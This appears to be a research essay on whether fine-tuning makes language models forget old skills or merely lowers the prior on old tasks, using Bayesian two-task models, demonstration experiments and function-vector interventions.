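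The damage also comes early. If the answers have a noise variance of 1 and all weights have the same learning rate, 86% of the damage has occurred by τ = 1, when the old task's prior has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.39. With other values the prior could change before the skill, so experiments are needed to determine which changes first. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on a synthetic grammar quickly stopped generating text by the old rules, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in context only after much longer fine-tuning. This result is closer to the case of separate weights, although the skill was spared only temporarily.

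Training on a new task does not have to damage an old one that shares its weights. To a first approximation, one training step changes the old task's log-likelihood in proportion to the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the old skill improves, and if they are perpendicular, it stays the same. In the example with numbers, setting u_old to −0.5 would also restore the right answer, but the new data produce almost no gradient on u_old, so some old-task examples would have to be mixed in to change it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that regularising on pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that the model can largely generate this data itself. It also reports that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity. This is true in the example as well, where a model with only the shared weight s could not answer 0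 in one task and 1 in the other. Most of the paper's experiments on this used models with at most 46 million parameters, so the capacity requirement may matter less for large models fine-tuned on one narrow task.

Whether gradient descent produces separate skills depends on the training. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) is probably the closest published work to the two-task model. It studies simple two-layer networks whose weights and gates were trained together. With suitable regularisation, different learning rates for weights and gates, and long enough blocks of each task, the weights formed modules for different tasks and the gates switched between them, which protected the modules. If any of these conditions was missing, the networks fell into what the paper calls a forgetful regime, in which they lost and relearned their knowledge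 after every change of task. Nobody chooses these conditions when pretraining a language model, so we can't assume that the model will develop separate skills.

Research on people offers a precedent for the assumption. *Structuring the World*, an article on human statistical learning, describes theories in which people infer the current context and keep a separate memory for each one. Its supporting evidence includes savings, the tendency to relearn something faster than one first learned it. The two-task model predicts strong savings. On clear examples of the old task, Δ falls at a rate of π_new, which is close to 1 when the new task dominates. About 8 units of old-task training would therefore undo the shift in the prior that took 1,005 units. But quick relearning is weak evidence for a hidden skill, because a partly damaged skill could also recover faster than a new one forms.

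### How the training method matters

Two common features of fine-tuning change the result. The first is the optimiser. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A gradient that is always a thousand times smaller therefore leads to steps of about the same size. In the two-task model, the old skill is protected because its gradients are small. Adam scales them up again, which would cancel most of that protection. Δ would also rise at a roughly steady rate instead of slowing down. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* notes that its results are specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes them. But Adam does not magnify the old task's small contribution in a weight that both tasks use, because the new task's gradient sets the scale there.

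Developers also often compute the loss only on the answer and not on the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did. The slope for Δ then becomes

P(new task | prompt and answer) − P(new task | prompt)

Training shifts the prior only if the answer adds information about the task beyond what the prompt gives. If the prompt already favours the new task by 1,000 to 1, 1,005 units of training lower the old task's prior only from 0.5 to 0.33. With a prompt that favours neither task, the same training lowers it to 0.001. Fine-tuning on prompts with clear instructions should therefore shift the prior less than fine-tuning on bare inputs.

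This makes the nutrition model harder to explain. Its training prompts described the nutrition task in detail, and the original model could already tell meals from other text, so it probably had little uncertainty about which task to do. If Tang and colleagues trained on the answers alone, a change in the prior probably doesn't fully explain why the model later estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!". Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model interprets its prompts, or its ability to handle off-topic text.

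### How demonstrations make up for a low prior

Suppose that fine-tuning has lowered the old task's prior from 0.5 to 0.001, and that a zero-shot prompt favours the old task by 20 to 1. Before fine-tuning the odds were 20 to 1 in favour of the old task, a posterior of 95%. After fine-tuning they are

(0.001/0.999) × 20 = 0.02

which is a posterior of 2%. The prompt contains as much evidence as before, but the model now starts from odds of 999 to 1 against the old task.

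Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds by 3, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it does the old task and never when it does the new one.

| Demonstrations | Odds of the old task | Posterior of the old task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 1.62 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 4.86 | 83% | 75% |
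| 7 | 43.8 | 98% | 88% |

Four demonstrations raise the posterior to 62%, and seven take it past its original 95%. The model's skill is 90% in every row.

The constant factor of 3 is an idealisation, since later demonstrations tend to count for less. Bigelow and colleagues give a formula for the number of demonstrations at which the two tasks become equally likely, which without steering is

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

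Here b is the log odds before any demonstrations, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how quickly later demonstrations lose force. In the example, b is −3.9 and γ is log 3, or about 1.1. The crossover comes at 3.6 demonstrations when α = 0 and at 12.7 when α = 0.5. In their experiments with characters, the formula's predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

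When α is 0, longer training raises the crossover N* slowly. Increasing τ from a thousand to a million lowers the old task's prior to about one in a million, but N* only rises from 3.6 to 9.8 demonstrations, because each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the old task. When α is 0.5, the same increase in τ raises N* from 12.7 to about 97, which may be more than a prompt can hold if the demonstrations are long.

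No finite amount of evidence can overcome a prior of exactly zero, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the evidence. For this reason, Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the prior has support on the whole family of concepts. In the two-task model, gradient descent never brings the prior to zero, because Δ stays finite after any finite amount of training. If the prior did reach zero, even training on old-task examples could not raise it, because the old task's responsibility for them would also be zero. A real network could still learn the skill again from scratch, but it would not be recovering the old one.

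### Prior, reading and skill

People who say fine-tuning leaves the skill intact may have different changes in mind. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the old task are its prior log odds plus the evidence from the prompt. A *changed prior* alters the prior log odds. A *changed reading* alters the evidence, so that the same words count less in favour of the old task, or even against it. A *changed skill* alters the answers the model gives once the task is settled. Jiang and colleagues place forgetting mainly in P(θ | prompt), which combines the prior with the reading, so their conclusion does not establish which of the two changed.

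The three changes can produce the same zero-shot score, but we can tell them apart by varying the number of demonstrations. In the next table, all three versions of the fine-tuned model start at the same score. The changed-prior row uses the numbers from the worked example. In the changed-reading row, the prior is still 0.5, but the model treats the prompt as 50 to 1 evidence for the new task, and each demonstration multiplies the odds of the old task by only 1.5. In the changed-skill row, the model infers the task as well as it did before fine-tuning but answers correctly less than 2% of the time.

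| What fine-tuning changed | 0 demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Prior | 2% | 56% | 89% | 90% |
| Reading | 2% | 8% | 31% | 84% |
| Skill | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If fine-tuning changes the model's prior over tasks, it delays the recovery. If it changes how the model reads the prompt, it also makes the recovery slower. If it changes the skill itself, it lowers the score that the model can reach. Fine-tuning could make all three changes at once.

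Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used this idea to estimate the changes separately. For the expected probability of the next example after n demonstrations, they derived the formula

[P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋]

The ρ terms are the priors of the demonstrated task and its rivals. P₊, which measures skill, is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own examples, and P₋ is the probability that other tasks give to them. K is the strength of each demonstration as evidence. The formula only partly separates skill from how the model reads the prompt, because K depends on the ratio of P₊ to P₋. If the model gets worse at a task, demonstrations of that task also become less convincing. This seems right as a description of Bayesian inference, but it means that a damaged skill can look partly like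 a changed reading of the prompt.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five equally likely concepts. Before fine-tuning, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, matching the true prior, and K rose with the length of the demonstrations. They then fine-tuned the networks on a single concept. The amount of fine-tuning data ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining set. Past a certain amount, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that concept. They conclude that smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly change the prior but not the model's knowledge of each task, while larger amounts also reduce its knowledge of the other concepts.

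This is the best direct support for the two-task picture, because the tasks were known in advance and the fit could have shown a change in skill instead. When Arora and colleagues trained the networks on pairs of preferred and rejected texts rather than fine-tuning them, the fitted skill did fall for every concept, including the favoured one. The fine-tuning results are less encouraging for larger networks, where the prior took more fine-tuning to shift but the skills changed at about the same point as in smaller ones. A larger model might therefore have a narrower range in which the prior has moved and the skill has not.

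The fits also don't establish that the networks perform Bayesian inference. After fine-tuning, the Bayesian formula had a normalised error of 0.0704, slightly higher than the 0.0684 to 0.0695 of three formulas with no Bayesian basis. Before fine-tuning, the Bayesian formula was the best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas fit equally well and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

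### Can the account be wrong?

The task-inference account can fit any set of scores if it places no limits on how fine-tuning changes the model's reading of demonstrations. If a few demonstrations restore an old skill, a defender of the account can say that they overcame a low prior, and if they do not, that the model no longer reads them as evidence for the old task. For example, replacing the factor of 1.5 with 1 in the changed-reading row of the table makes the score 2% for any number of demonstrations, just as it would be if the skill were gone.

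Jiang and colleagues found this problem in practice. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a series of classification tasks and tested it on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending to a passage. Its zero-shot score fell from 57.89 to 47.37. With five demonstrations, it fell from 58.95 to 24.21, about what guessing among four endings would give. They give the zero-shot loss as 8.94 points in their discussion, but that figure comes from a different training series in their results. The five-shot score fell much more than the zero-shot score, but it should have held up better if fine-tuning had only lowered the prior of the old task and the demonstrations were evidence for that task.

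Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a "distorted" mapping from prompts to θ, meaning that the model reads prompts differently. They may be right, but the scores fit other explanations just as well. The demonstrations may have resembled the classification examples from fine-tuning, and so favoured the new tasks even if the model read prompts as before. Or fine-tuning may have damaged the ability to use demonstrations, which is itself a skill. The result rules out the simple explanation that the prior falls and demonstrations make up for it, at least for this model and benchmark. It would support the wider account only if something other than these scores also showed that the reading had changed.

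The best reply is to restrict the account before testing it, which is fairly easy for a changed prior. Bigelow and colleagues point out that changing the prior shifts the log odds by the same amount for every input. In the worked example the shift is 6.9, so the probability of the old task drops from 95% to 2% on a prompt that favours it by 20 to 1, but only from nearly 100% to 95% on one that favours it by 20,000 to 1. An experimenter can therefore estimate the strength of the evidence in the original model, keep it fixed, and fit only the prior to the fine-tuned model's zero-shot score. The fitted prior then predicts the score on every other prompt. If the predicted score with four demonstrations is 56% and the model scores 8%, a changed prior alone is not the explanation.

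To tell a changed reading of the task from a changed skill, the experimenter needs a measure of the task variable that does not depend on the model's answers to the same questions. The function vectors that Jiang and colleagues extract from the model's activations are one candidate. Suppose such a measure reliably identifies the task in the original model, and in the fine-tuned model it indicates the old task while the answers are still wrong. Then the reading is correct and the skill must have changed, so the task-inference account would be false for that model and task. Assuming that the skill stays fixed requires evidence, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Tang and colleagues make this assumption in their proofs, but they compare the parent model's answers with and without extra context, and the same weights produce both.

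The measure itself can be misleading. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior odds from behaviour rather than observing them directly, and in some models their steering vectors had no clear effect. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger. An intervention meant to set one task could likewise affect other tasks or the skill itself, so an improved score would not show that the model had lacked only the right task. Experimenters can check for this by applying the same intervention to the original model. If it only corrects the task, it should change very little there, because the task is already clear.

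## Which prompts should bring a lost skill back, and do they?

If fine-tuning mainly lowers the prior of an old task, then a prompt that makes the old task clear enough should bring the skill back. The two-task model turns this idea into predictions about particular prompts. Let E be the log odds that the original model gives the old task after reading a prompt without demonstrations. Let Δ be the shift that fine-tuning makes in favour of the new task, g the evidence in each demonstration, and n the number of demonstrations. After fine-tuning,

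log odds of the old task = E − Δ + n × g

The score is the skill multiplied by the probability that corresponds to these log odds.

### Four predictions

1. Prompts unlike the fine-tuning data should recover more. The less a prompt resembles that data, the higher E should be. With the earlier example's Δ of 6.9, the fine-tuned model gives the old task even odds if the original model favoured it by 1,000 to 1. An unfamiliar format helps only if it still suits the old task, because random characters are improbable under both tasks and favour neither. The prediction fails if the original model handles two formats equally well and the fine-tuned model does no better with the less familiar one.

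2. An explicit statement of the task should help, because it raises E. It counts as evidence only if it is more probable under the old task than under the new one, so an instruction that also accompanied every fine-tuning example is worth little. The prediction fails if a new instruction reliably steers the original model on ambiguous inputs but makes no difference to the fine-tuned one.

3. Demonstrations should help, and the old task should become as likely as the new one at n = (Δ − E)/g, which is the remaining log odds against it divided by the evidence per demonstration. The prediction fails if demonstrations improve the original model's score but leave the fine-tuned model's score flat or lower it.

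4. Tasks that the model easily mistakes for the new one should suffer most, because their prompts have a low E. But a mistake about the task costs nothing if both tasks call for the same answer. The prediction therefore concerns tasks that look like the new one and need different answers, and it fails if they lose no more than tasks that look quite different.

A model's errors can also help distinguish the two explanations. A model that has inferred the wrong task should give answers that would suit the new task, whereas a model that has lost a skill could go wrong in any way.

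### A model that answers "True" to everything

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found the expected kind of error. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model from 2020 with 13 billion weights, on the RTE dataset. Each example has two sentences, and the model answers "True" or "False" depending on whether one follows from the other. After 300 training steps, the model also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even with a demonstration in the prompt. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation.

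The effect of adding demonstrations fits the account much less well. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except the translation and summary scores, which measure overlap with a reference text.

| Test | Before, 1 demonstration | Before, 4 | After, 1 | After, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 19.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 8.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 2.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
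| CB (same format as RTE) | 46.43 | 51.79 | 73.21 | 82.14 |

If each demonstration tripled the odds of the old task, three more should have raised the TriviaQA score from 0.15% to about 3.6%, but the score fell slightly. Either the demonstrations barely changed which task the fine-tuned model inferred, or its tendency to answer "True" or "False" did not depend on the inferred task.

The habit also formed early. Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels, so that the model could learn the format of the answers but nothing about entailment, and compared the resulting gradient with the ordinary one. At the first step the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 1), but by step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. In this experiment the model learned the format of the new task before most of its content, which is the order the task-inference account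 requires.

Their remedy, ProMoT, fits the two-task model. They first freeze the language model and train a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Then they fine-tune the language model with the soft prompt attached, and remove the prompt before testing other tasks. The soft prompt makes the task clear during training, which should keep the shift in the prior small. With ProMoT, the one-demonstration TriviaQA score stayed at 17.64%, and RTE accuracy was 92.78%, slightly above the 92.06% from ordinary fine-tuning.

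Attaching a written demonstration to every training input should also make the task clearer and so protect the prior, but it did not help, and mT5 then scored 0.03% on TriviaQA. Perhaps a single demonstration gave mT5 very little information about the task, since its accuracy on RTE before fine-tuning was only 47.65%, about chance. ProMoT's success shows that a model can learn RTE without losing its ability to answer trivia questions, but it leaves open what ordinary fine-tuning does to that ability, because the two methods produce different weights.

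### Asking the same question in another form

Some recently reported losses disappear when researchers change the form of the answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answers, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models evidently still had the knowledge, and the first test partly measured how well they kept to a format. One model still had a separate loss of 3.2 points in general ability in Greek after the researchers repaired its formatting.

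*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while also being trained to unlearn other datasets. The models often stopped answering multiple-choice questions in that format, and the scoring counted every answer in another format as wrong. The paper calls this superficial forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include deliberate unlearning, so the result may not carry over to it.

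Both findings are good evidence that a lower score need not mean lost knowledge, but they are weaker evidence for task inference. A constrained format can help the model infer the task, or it can block the wrong kind of output from a model that had already inferred it. An experimenter could separate these effects by changing the question's format without restricting the answer.

The nutrition model comes close to this test, and the result counts against the account. A meal description in Turkish is plainly unlike the English ones in its training data, yet the model almost never answered in the user's language, although the prompt told it to. A defender of the account can reply that Tang and colleagues used the same long instructions in training and testing, so most of the prompt still resembled the fine-tuning data, and the instruction about language was no sign that a different task was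 wanted. This reply is reasonable, and researchers could test it. If it is right, a newly worded request for an answer in Turkish should work better than the original instruction.

### When the original instruction stops working

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, studied models that fail even when the prompt states the old task. They trained Qwen2, Mistral and Llama 2 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on a series of language tasks. In one example, a model is instructed to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but it answers "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a different task in the series. It seems to be doing the wrong task, despite an instruction it used to follow.

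They first tried to restore the old answers by giving the model the opening part of a correct rationale, a written explanation that leads to the answer. According to their own check, the first fifth of a rationale doesn't give the answer away. With that fifth, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models partly recovered. Llama 2 13B needed about 40% of the rationale to return steadily to its old level, and the smallest Qwen2 model needed 80%. Excerpts that long supply some of the reasoning, so only the partial recovery with the first fifth is good evidence that the skill remained.

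Next, Sun and colleagues used an automatic search to find meaningless strings to add to the instruction. For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. With the added strings, the models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. The researchers consider this direct evidence that the models had not forgotten the tasks.

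This conclusion is too strong. Sun and colleagues ran the search separately for each question, looking for strings that produced the correct answer or the opening of a suitable rationale. When a task has only two or three possible answers, such a search might also get the right one from a model that never had the skill. They could have checked for this by searching for strings that produce wrong answers, or by running the search on a model that had never learned the task.

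Their own comparison of rationales also gives reason for doubt. On MNLI, another test of entailment, they measured the word overlap between each rationale and the one the model had written before it forgot the task. Paraphrases of the old rationales scored 0.664. The model's rationales after forgetting scored 0.276 without the added strings and 0.287 with them. The strings thus restored the answers but very little of the old reasoning, and Sun and colleagues note that the model still tended to write words related to the new task. When they trained the model again on some old examples, the overlap rose to 0.439, but that training could have either rebuilt the skill or uncovered it.

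Sun and colleagues also estimated how strongly each rationale depended on the instruction. Incorrect rationales generally depended on it less than correct ones did. If this measure is right, fine-tuning changed how the model processes instructions, and a lower prior is not the whole explanation. This change would also limit the second prediction, because a model that gives instructions little weight will not recover much when a prompt states the task more explicitly.

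### Flipped labels

Experiments with flipped labels can distinguish a change in a model's prior from a change in how it interprets demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 32 demonstrations of tasks such as sentiment analysis, with every label reversed, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the answers by the normal labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%, and one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the labels should score above 50%.

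They compared PaLM, a family of models from 2022 with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it was largely following the reversed labels. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. If a model applies either rule correctly 90% of the time, an accuracy of 31% corresponds to a posterior probability of about 74% for the reversed rule, or odds of 2.8 to 1, and an accuracy of 50% corresponds to even odds. On these assumptions, instruction tuning only had to reduce the odds by a factor of about 3 to bring accuracy from 31% up to chance.

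Instruction tuning does not seem to have done this by making the models worse at learning from demonstrations in general. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6% for the smallest model. The tuned models could still learn which labels went with which inputs when no familiar task competed. A changed prior should produce this pattern, and of all the experiments on demonstrations, this one fits the account best. However, it tests a preference between two rules, not a difficult skill that fine-tuning might have damaged.

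Later studies found that the effect depends on the training data and the model. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels followed flipped labels much more often than instruction-tuned models did, although the symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that in Llama 2, flipped labels changed the answers of large models more than those of small ones. This held for the chat versions, and the effect was similar or stronger in the versions without instruction tuning. So instruction tuning does not always prevent a model from following demonstrations that contradict the usual meaning of the labels.

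### Which tasks suffer most

In the RTE experiment, performance did not fall on the tests that shared RTE's format, which appears to contradict the fourth prediction. Accuracy on CB rose from 46.43% to 73.21%, while performance on trivia and translation collapsed. But CB, like RTE, tests entailment, so a model that mistakes it for RTE will still tend to answer correctly.

A better test needs tasks that resemble the new one but require different answers. Wang and colleagues ran one by fine-tuning mT5 on English-to-French translation. A request for a German translation looks very similar, but a French answer to it is useless. With four demonstrations, the German score fell from 8.83 to 0.18, a loss of 98%. TriviaQA lost 83%, a second set of factual questions lost 53%, and XSum, a summarization task, lost 21%. This order fits the qualified prediction, although the German and summarization scores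 started so low that the percentages are rough.

Training on RTE and French translation together gave a similar result. With one demonstration, the TriviaQA score fell only from 17.58% to 15.76%, while the German translation score fell from 3.97 to 0.88. Learning two answer formats seems to have stopped the model from applying either one to trivia questions, but it did not protect German translation, the task most like French translation.

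In apparent contrast, Jiang and colleagues found more forgetting when the function vectors of the training and test tasks were less similar. Studies of smaller networks had linked greater similarity to greater forgetting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dissimilar training tasks add a wider variety of functions to the model, which makes it harder to find the right one.

A function vector represents what the model does with an input, and two tasks can have similar prompts but very different functions. German and French translation might be an example, depending on how a model represents the target language. The result is therefore compatible with the qualified prediction but does not support it, because Jiang and colleagues did not vary prompt similarity and answer similarity separately. They also measured the similarity of the model's last-layer hidden states and found no clear relationship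 with forgetting, so general resemblance between tasks does not seem to predict which ones the model forgets.

### When demonstrations make the score worse

The result that fits the account worst comes from the same experiments. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models from 2023 and 2024 on series of five tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. In one series, all five tasks were sentiment analysis. The table gives the models' HellaSwag scores before and after that series.

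| Model | Zero-shot, before | Zero-shot, after | Five-shot, before | Five-shot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.89 | 47.37 | 58.95 | 24.21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.47 | 65.79 | 75.26 | 66.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.68 | 63.16 | 79.47 | 66.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.58 | 79.47 | 85.26 | 79.47 |

In every row the five-shot score fell more than the zero-shot score. This is still consistent with a shifted prior. Suppose that, given a zero-shot prompt, the original model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two tasks. It scores 90% when it infers the old task and 0% otherwise, and each demonstration triples the odds of the old task. The original model then scores 45% with no demonstrations and 90% with five. If fine-tuning lowers the old task's prior from 0.5 to 0.001, these scores become 0.1% and 18%. The five-shot score falls by 72 points and the zero-shot score by 45, although only the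 prior has changed.

After fine-tuning, however, Llama 2 7B did worse with helpful demonstrations than without them, which is inconsistent with a shifted prior. Each score comes from 190 questions, so the 23-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

We can estimate how far this result is from the prediction. HellaSwag has four options, so suppose the model guesses at random whenever it infers the wrong task. A zero-shot score of 47.37% then implies a 68% posterior for the right task, and demonstrations should raise it. To lower it to 5% instead, five demonstrations would have to cut the odds by a factor of 40, so each one would have to roughly halve the odds of the task it demonstrates.

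Jiang and colleagues give results for 21 combinations of model and training series, averaged over four benchmarks. In all 21, fine-tuning changed the five-shot average less favorably than the zero-shot average. But in 14, the fine-tuned model still scored higher with demonstrations than without. The reversal appeared in the other seven, five of which used Llama 2 7B, so it may depend largely on that model.

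Part of the general pattern also has a harmless explanation, which is that fine-tuning can teach a model something that demonstrations already supplied. This makes the average zero-shot loss look smaller. Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored 5.02 on an object-counting test without demonstrations and 37.89 with five, probably because the demonstrations showed it how to give the answer. After the sentiment series, its zero-shot score rose to 15.30 and its five-shot score stayed the same. This does not explain the HellaSwag result, because Llama 2 7B did almost equally well on that test with and without demonstrations before fine-tuning.

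Jiang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning biased the model's interpretation of demonstrations towards the new task. Their evidence is that five-shot scores and function vectors changed together. As Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on a series of text-generation tasks, its five-shot score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, dropped faster than its zero-shot score while the function vector was shifting, and recovered when the vector became stable. Across models and stages of training, performance also followed the similarity of function vectors more closely than it followed how far the weights had moved.

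At least some of the lost ability must have been suppressed rather than erased, because the later tasks in that series contained no demonstrations and so could not have directly retrained the model to use them. But the recovery was incomplete, with a final score of 42.63% compared with 57.89% before fine-tuning.

The function vectors provide less support than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compute them from prompts with ten demonstrations, by adding up the activations of ten attention heads that matter for in-context learning. The vector would change and the five-shot score would fall if fine-tuning damaged those heads, but also if the heads still worked and represented the wrong task. The correlation therefore can't show whether the model misreads the demonstrations or its ability to use them is damaged. Such damage is plausible, because every training prompt was zero-shot and the fine-tuning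 adjusted the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which help determine what the model takes from earlier text.

After fine-tuning on a more varied series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 67.37% on five-shot HellaSwag, higher than before fine-tuning. That series also used zero-shot training prompts, so training without demonstrations is not enough to cause the collapse. Five similar sentiment tasks may have taught the model to treat any list of short labelled examples as sentiment analysis, as Jiang and colleagues' reply would imply. But the varied series may also have given the model better practice at answering the kind of question used in HellaSwag.

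The model's wrong answers could help decide between these explanations. If the demonstrations made the model infer sentiment analysis, many of its answers to HellaSwag should be sentiment labels, or choices that follow the tone of the passage. If the model had lost the ability to use demonstrations, it should also do badly on new tasks with meaningless labels, such as the "foo" and "bar" test, where Flan-PaLM improved.

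## Does restoring the task signal inside the model restore the skill?

A model has to infer its task from the prompt, but researchers can also insert a task signal directly into its activations. If this restores a fine-tuned model's old score, the skill probably survived fine-tuning and the model was failing to identify the task. Jiang and colleagues ran this test with function vectors.

### Extracting a function vector

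In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) developed the method on pretrained models. The method searches for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that carry information about the task.

1. Give the model many prompts with correct demonstrations of a task. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
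2. Make a second set of prompts with the answers shuffled. In an example from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), "dog → perro" and "cat → gato" become "dog → gato" and "cat → perro". The words are the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate translation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure the head's causal effect:

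   P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects. The function vector θ_T for task T is the sum of their average outputs on that task.

Todd and colleagues selected 10 heads for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 20 for Llama 2 7B. Jiang and colleagues used 10 for every model. To apply the vector, one adds it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt. The hidden state is the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

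On six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capitals, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right when the prompt contained only the input word, and 57.5% when the function vector was added. Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so the vector brought out abilities the model already had.

The vector has much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation that later layers carry out. It also does more than make certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the originals. On antonyms, the substitute reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the real vector. On capitals, it reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, so for some tasks much of the benefit may come from indicating what kind of answer to give.

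### From function vector to task variable

Jiang and colleagues treat the function vector as a measurable stand-in for the task variable θ. Their reasoning starts from the claim that fixing the selected heads' total output at θ_T makes the model perform task T:

P(y | x, Σ h = θ_T) → f_T(y | x)

Here h stands for the outputs of the selected heads, and f_T is the model's function for the task. This function has the same form as the skill term, P(answer | prompt, θ), in the weighted average over tasks. Forgetting can then occur because the prompt no longer produces the right vector or because the vector no longer produces the right function. An earlier paper, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024), used a similar vector and concluded that fine-tuned models tend to lose the ability to follow instructions rather than world knowledge.

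To see whether the vectors track forgetting, Jiang and colleagues extracted the vector for each test task after every stage of fine-tuning and compared it with the original model's. When they trained Llama 2 7B on a series of five text-generation tasks, the similarity explained most of the variation in its zero-shot HellaSwag score (R² = 0.873), but that correlation rests on only about half a dozen points. With 40 points per benchmark from several models and series, they found a clear relationship on three of four, the exception being object counting, where the models had little skill to lose.

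Like the link between the vectors and five-shot scores, this correlation does not show which of the two sources is responsible. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), which proposes another method against forgetting, treats a large change in a function vector as a sign that fine-tuning has damaged or erased the model's circuit for the task. Jiang and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the model activates the wrong function.

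The measurement also depends on which heads are used. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for causal heads during fine-tuning, the top ten gradually changed, but they judged the change slow enough to keep using the original heads. Part of the measured drift could still come from the task signal moving to other heads, in which case the vector would understate the signal's strength.

Function vectors may also be too narrow to represent a whole task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they work mainly at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and have limited scope when a task combines independent parts. The researchers could not get Gemma 3 models to perform a task from a zero-shot prompt using function vectors. So if a function vector fails to restore a long or complex skill, that is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

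### Adding the old task and subtracting the new one

In their first intervention, Jiang and colleagues took a test task's vector from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model. In one set of results, this raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average. Llama 2 7B's zero-shot score had fallen from 57.89 by 8.9 points after the text-generation series and by 10.5 after the sentiment series. The 7.3-point gain appears to be an average over stages of training, so it can't be subtracted directly from these final losses, although a gain of that size would make up most of either one.

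The gain is also somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues tried the vector in layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and reported the best result. Suppose a useless vector changes 19 of the 190 test answers, each as likely to go from wrong to right as the reverse. The score then moves by about 2.3 points in a typical trial, and the best of five independent trials gains 2.7 points on average. Averaging over stages doesn't remove this bias if each stage gets its own best layer.

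Trying several layers is reasonable because a vector's effect can depend on where it is added. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a vector that changed answers from London to Paris in two small models when added at a well-chosen layer, but had no effect at the middle layer. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting the score on another keeps that choice from inflating the score.

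A more serious difficulty is that function vectors can improve models that have forgotten nothing. Jiang and colleagues added them to the original Llama 2 7B chat model and found large zero-shot gains on antonyms, a Spanish translation task and a version of CommonsenseQA with different instructions. Measuring repair therefore requires adding the vector to both the fine-tuned and original models and comparing their gains. If the original also gained 5 points on HellaSwag, only 2.3 points of the fine-tuned model's 7.3-point gain would count as repair.

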